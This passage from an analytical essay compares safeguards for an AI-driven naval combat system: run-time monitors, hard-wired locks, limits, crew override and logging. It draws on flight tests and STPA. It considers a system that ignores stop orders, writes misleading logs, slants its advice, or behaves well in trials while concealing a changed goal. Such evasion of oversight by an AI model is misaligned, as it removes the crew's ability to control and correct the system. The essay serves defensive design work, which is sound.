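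*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an instructor shouting over the radio for another pilot to recover from a dive. During his third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's partner, Lockheed Martin, puts the number of pilots at 13 in *Auto GCAS*.

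The system restricts pilots little, because it waits until the last instant to intervene. Its weaknesses in a war are that it relies on GPS, according to AFRL, and on a terrain map that somebody must keep correct. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that it also contains no machine learning and supervises a human pilot. The same paper nevertheless describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify neural-network controllers in the near term.

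Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a version that has to cope with someone who is trying to break the limits. In September 2024 they installed their software on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and asked the pilot to fly through an altitude floor, a ceiling and the edge of a permitted area. The software kept calculating what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. It then mixed the pilot's command with the command for that turn:

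command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · safe turn

λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during the predicted turn, and *β* sets how sharply the software reacts. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to nothing, λ rises to 1 and the software flies the turn. When λ is 0.8, the aircraft follows a blend of 20% the pilot's input and 80% the safe turn.

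The software completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test, and in another test it kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it. But the aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, bounced up and down when the pilot tried to descend past the altitude floor, and sometimes lost freedom to maneuver well before it reached the floor. The software's guarantee also depends on a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

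A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is the nearest thing in these tests to a controller whose goal has changed. The monitor needs no information about his goal, only about where his commands would take the aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that also checks the backup controller as it runs, without using internal information about either controller. In one case study, this prevented collisions between simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the X-62 pilot only moved the controls. He didn't try to alter the monitor's software or feed it a false position, as a capable AI system or an enemy might.

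A weapon is harder to protect in this way than an aircraft, because level flight is nearly always safe, while neither firing nor holding fire is always safe for a ship that may be under attack. A monitor can enforce a limit it can measure, such as the edge of an area, but it can't prevent a wrong choice of target inside that area. There appears to be no comparable published test of limits on target type.

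### Tracing one stop order

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, even when no part has broken. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback they receive, and look for orders that could lead to a loss.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to plan a hypothetical flight test of an aircraft flown by a neural network. In its version of the method, an order can be unsafe because somebody fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or late, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.

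All four can happen when the patrol ship's captain has to decide whether to stop an attack on a possible airliner. She may never give the order to stop, because her display shows the airliner as a missile. She may wrongly believe the target is an airliner and stop a shot the ship needs. She may give the order after the interceptor has launched. Or the order may lapse while the airliner is still close, or remain in force when a real missile appears.

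Even a correct and timely order has to pass through several links.

| Link | How it can fail | Does it need the combat system's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Captain learns of the danger | Display omits the airliner or calls it a missile | Yes, if she has no other source |
| Captain tells the operator | Noise or an ambiguous order | No |
| Operator presses "stop" | Wrong button, or nobody at the console | No |
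| Console sends the order to the combat system | Message lost, or software ignores it | Yes |
| Combat system tells the launcher to hold | It sends the command late or not at all | Yes |
| Launcher breaks the firing circuit | Stuck switch | No |
| Interceptor in flight aborts | No abort command, or too little time | Yes, if the system guides it |
| Display confirms the stop | It shows "safe" while the launcher is live | Yes, if the system controls the display |

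It would help to give the captain a second route, with a switch wired directly to the firing circuit and a lamp that the circuit itself lights. Neither her order nor its confirmation would then have to pass through the combat system. Two of the five weak links would remain, because she still has to learn of the danger and may still be unable to recall an interceptor.

Hobbs and colleagues' design has a similar route. When the pilot takes over, the command bypasses the neural network and goes to a selector that chooses between the pilot and the network. If the run-time monitor fails, it sends an error signal and the selector gives control to the pilot. The analysis also led the researchers to add missing signals to their diagram, including status reports from the network and a record of everything it did.

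Some causes, such as losing GPS or a hostile takeover of the aircraft, could disable several protections at once. A shared weakness can matter more than how good each safeguard is. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time independently, both fail once in 10,000 cases. Adding a shared cause that disables both once in 1,000 cases raises this to about one in 900. A second monitor that relies on the same radar may therefore add much less protection than a captain expects.

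STPA can show engineers which links would fail if a system ignored an order, but it doesn't estimate how likely the system is to ignore one. Barrett and colleagues, who apply STPA to AI, say their framework doesn't address alignment.

### A crew aboard and information from elsewhere

Hobbs and colleagues put a safety pilot aboard the test aircraft as the last protection. A ship's crew can do the same job if their controls bypass the combat system, for example by cutting power to the launcher or aiming a gun through its own sight. A joystick does not provide this protection if its commands go through the combat system's computer.

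Manual control is slow. If the nearest circuit breaker is a minute's walk away, a launcher that fires every ten seconds can use several interceptors before anyone reaches the breaker. A fast missile may arrive before anyone can aim a gun by hand. Keeping a crew aboard also exposes them to the missiles the system is supposed to stop.

The crew also need a reason to take over, and an independent source of information can give them one. They can check almost instantly a receiver that picks up airliners' identification signals and shows them on its own screen. An enemy drone can imitate these signals, so the captain may also want a lookout's report or a radio call, though the call might take more than a minute. A second AI adviser helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

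### Testing again and watching in service

Retesting does not slow the response to an attack, but it delays improvements. In one round of tests before the Air Force adopted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. After adoption, a test squadron continued to test fixes for problems found in service, the magazine reported.

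If *n* realistic trials produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

For 1,600 trials that is roughly 0.2%. Because an update can invalidate old results, a navy that updates its combat system every fortnight would need 1,600 new trials each time to keep the same confidence. The navy could use the new version only for advice until the tests are finished, or accept weaker evidence when an enemy's new tactic makes waiting more dangerous.

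Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that testing an autonomous system by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours. This is a good reason to keep locks and monitors simple and separate from the combat system. The navy can then test them thoroughly once, and the results stay valid through combat system updates that don't affect them or the signals they receive.

Logs and monitoring can reveal problems that the tests missed. Hobbs and colleagues' design records the neural network's inputs and outputs and when the run-time monitor is active. A rise from one intervention a month to ten would be a useful warning, even if every intervention worked. The recorder should get its data from the sensors and the firing circuit, because a log that the combat system writes about itself could leave out what matters. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons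 Rules* that a Senate committee's draft bill would require records of how systems select targets. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that three of ten officials surveyed by a congressional watchdog didn't know whether their AI projects would have continuous monitoring in service.

### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgements of how well each measure would prevent harm on the patrol ship. A dagger marks ratings that draw on a test or an accident, though none of those tests or accidents involved a weapon whose goal had changed. The ratings apply to a design in which the locks, limits and monitors are outside the combat system, and the system's own software runs the approval and veto arrangements.

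| Measure | Malfunction | Wrong objective from the start | Changed goal pursued openly | Changed goal concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weapon release | Strong: a stray command can't fire | Partial: the captain must spot the error | Strong: the launcher stays locked | Partial: false advice may get it unlocked |
| Limits on area, time and ammunition | Partial: fewer wrong shots | Partial: fewer wrong shots | Partial: fewer wrong shots | Partial: they work even if nobody suspects |
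| Run-time monitor | Strong for limits it can measure† | Partial: can't correct the choice of target | Partial: held against a hostile pilot† | Partial: harm inside the limits continues |
| Crew with manual control | Strong if they have practised | Partial: they must notice first | Strong if there is time | Weak: they see no reason to act |
| Independent information | Partial: exposes false contacts | Partial: may reveal the airliner | Weak: can't stop a shot | Partial: the best chance of exposing it |
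| Retesting after updates | Strong for faults that trials reproduce | Partial: trials must separate the goals | Partial: may catch it before service | Weak: the system may behave well in trials |
| Logs and monitoring | Partial: help prevent the next failure | Partial: may show a pattern | Weak: usually too late for the first shot | Partial: may expose a slow bias |
| Approval | Partial: people catch some errors | Partial: people catch some errors | Weak: the system may not wait | Weak: its requests look reasonable |
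| Veto | Weak: little time to object† | Weak: little time to object | Weak: the system may ignore a stop† | Weak: nobody sees a reason to object |
| Advisory-only system | Partial: people follow some bad advice† | Partial: people reject some bad advice | Strong: people can refuse | Weak: slanted advice and missing threats |

Approval and veto are weak against an open change in a system's goals because they rely on the system's own software to wait for permission or act on an order to stop. Connecting the request for approval to a separate lock removes this weakness, though the operator's screen may look the same. A navy that wants to know whether it has real approval over a weapon should therefore check the wiring as well as the procedures.

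If the captain knows only what the system tells her, the lock and an advisory-only system both still depend on honest reporting. They therefore protect her better against open disobedience than against concealment. Outside limits don't depend on the system's cooperation or honesty. The same is true of a run-time monitor with its own sensors, and of a crew with their own view and controls that bypass the software.

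No measure rates as strong against a concealed change in a system's goals. The most useful combination is probably an ammunition limit, which restricts the harm before anyone suspects the change, and independent information, which gives people a chance to discover it. Locks and limits can only prevent shots, so if the system leaves a real missile off its list, the ship needs another way to detect and destroy it, such as a separate defensive gun.

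### Speed, false orders and lost skills

Critics of hard limits can point out that battles rarely follow the plan the limits assume. Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Every limit removes some of that capacity. A writer in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that no command system can reconcile tight control with the flexibility war demands.

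Most of the delay comes from people changing a limit, since a circuit can check one almost instantly. The captain can make many of these changes before she enters the strait, and she can connect more interceptors when intelligence predicts a large attack. When most contacts are hostile, she may judge that waiting would do more harm than firing and leave the launcher unlocked, with the other limits still in place. She may still set a limit too low and lose the ship. Distrusting the system creates this risk, and a navy should compare it with the harm the system could do without limits.

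People may also defeat a lock because they fear it will delay them. The American armed forces resisted permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, for years, and reportedly set the unlocking code at missile silos to eight zeros. They accepted the locks partly because locked weapons are safer to disperse in a crisis, and dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy. A navy might accept separate locks on autonomous ships for a similar reason, if the locks let it send the ships to places where it would otherwise not risk them.

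Stop mechanisms create a different danger, because an enemy may learn to use them. Some nuclear locks disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, so a saboteur who reaches the keypad could trigger this deliberately. The designers accepted that risk because they would rather lose a warhead than let a thief use it, but a ship under attack can't accept losing its defences as readily.

False radio orders can't trigger a wired switch aboard the ship, but a traitor in the crew could still misuse it. An uncrewed ship needs a remote stop order, and its receiver should authenticate that order outside the combat system. If jamming cuts the link, the ship has to stop firing or continue within limits set in advance. Stopping is better near civilian traffic, but continuing within narrow limits may be better during a missile attack far from such traffic. Neither option is safe everywhere, so the commander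 has to choose one before the ship sails.

The last objection is that a crew who rarely fight without the combat system may not know how. Patriot officers lost some of their skills this way, and Liang reports that the Senate draft would require a study of how AI affects the skills of American forces. But stopping a launcher takes much less skill than defending a ship by hand. Engineers can make stopping the launcher as simple as turning a key and provide a separate automatic gun to defend the ship.

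Crews should still practise both by regularly switching off the combat system in safe waters. The captain can also use the crew's times from these exercises to decide how many interceptors to connect. If her crew take 40 seconds to stop a launcher that fires every ten seconds, it may fire four interceptors before they succeed. Until they get faster, connecting only two interceptors would halve the number of wrong shots she can't prevent, but it would also leave only two ready for a real attack.
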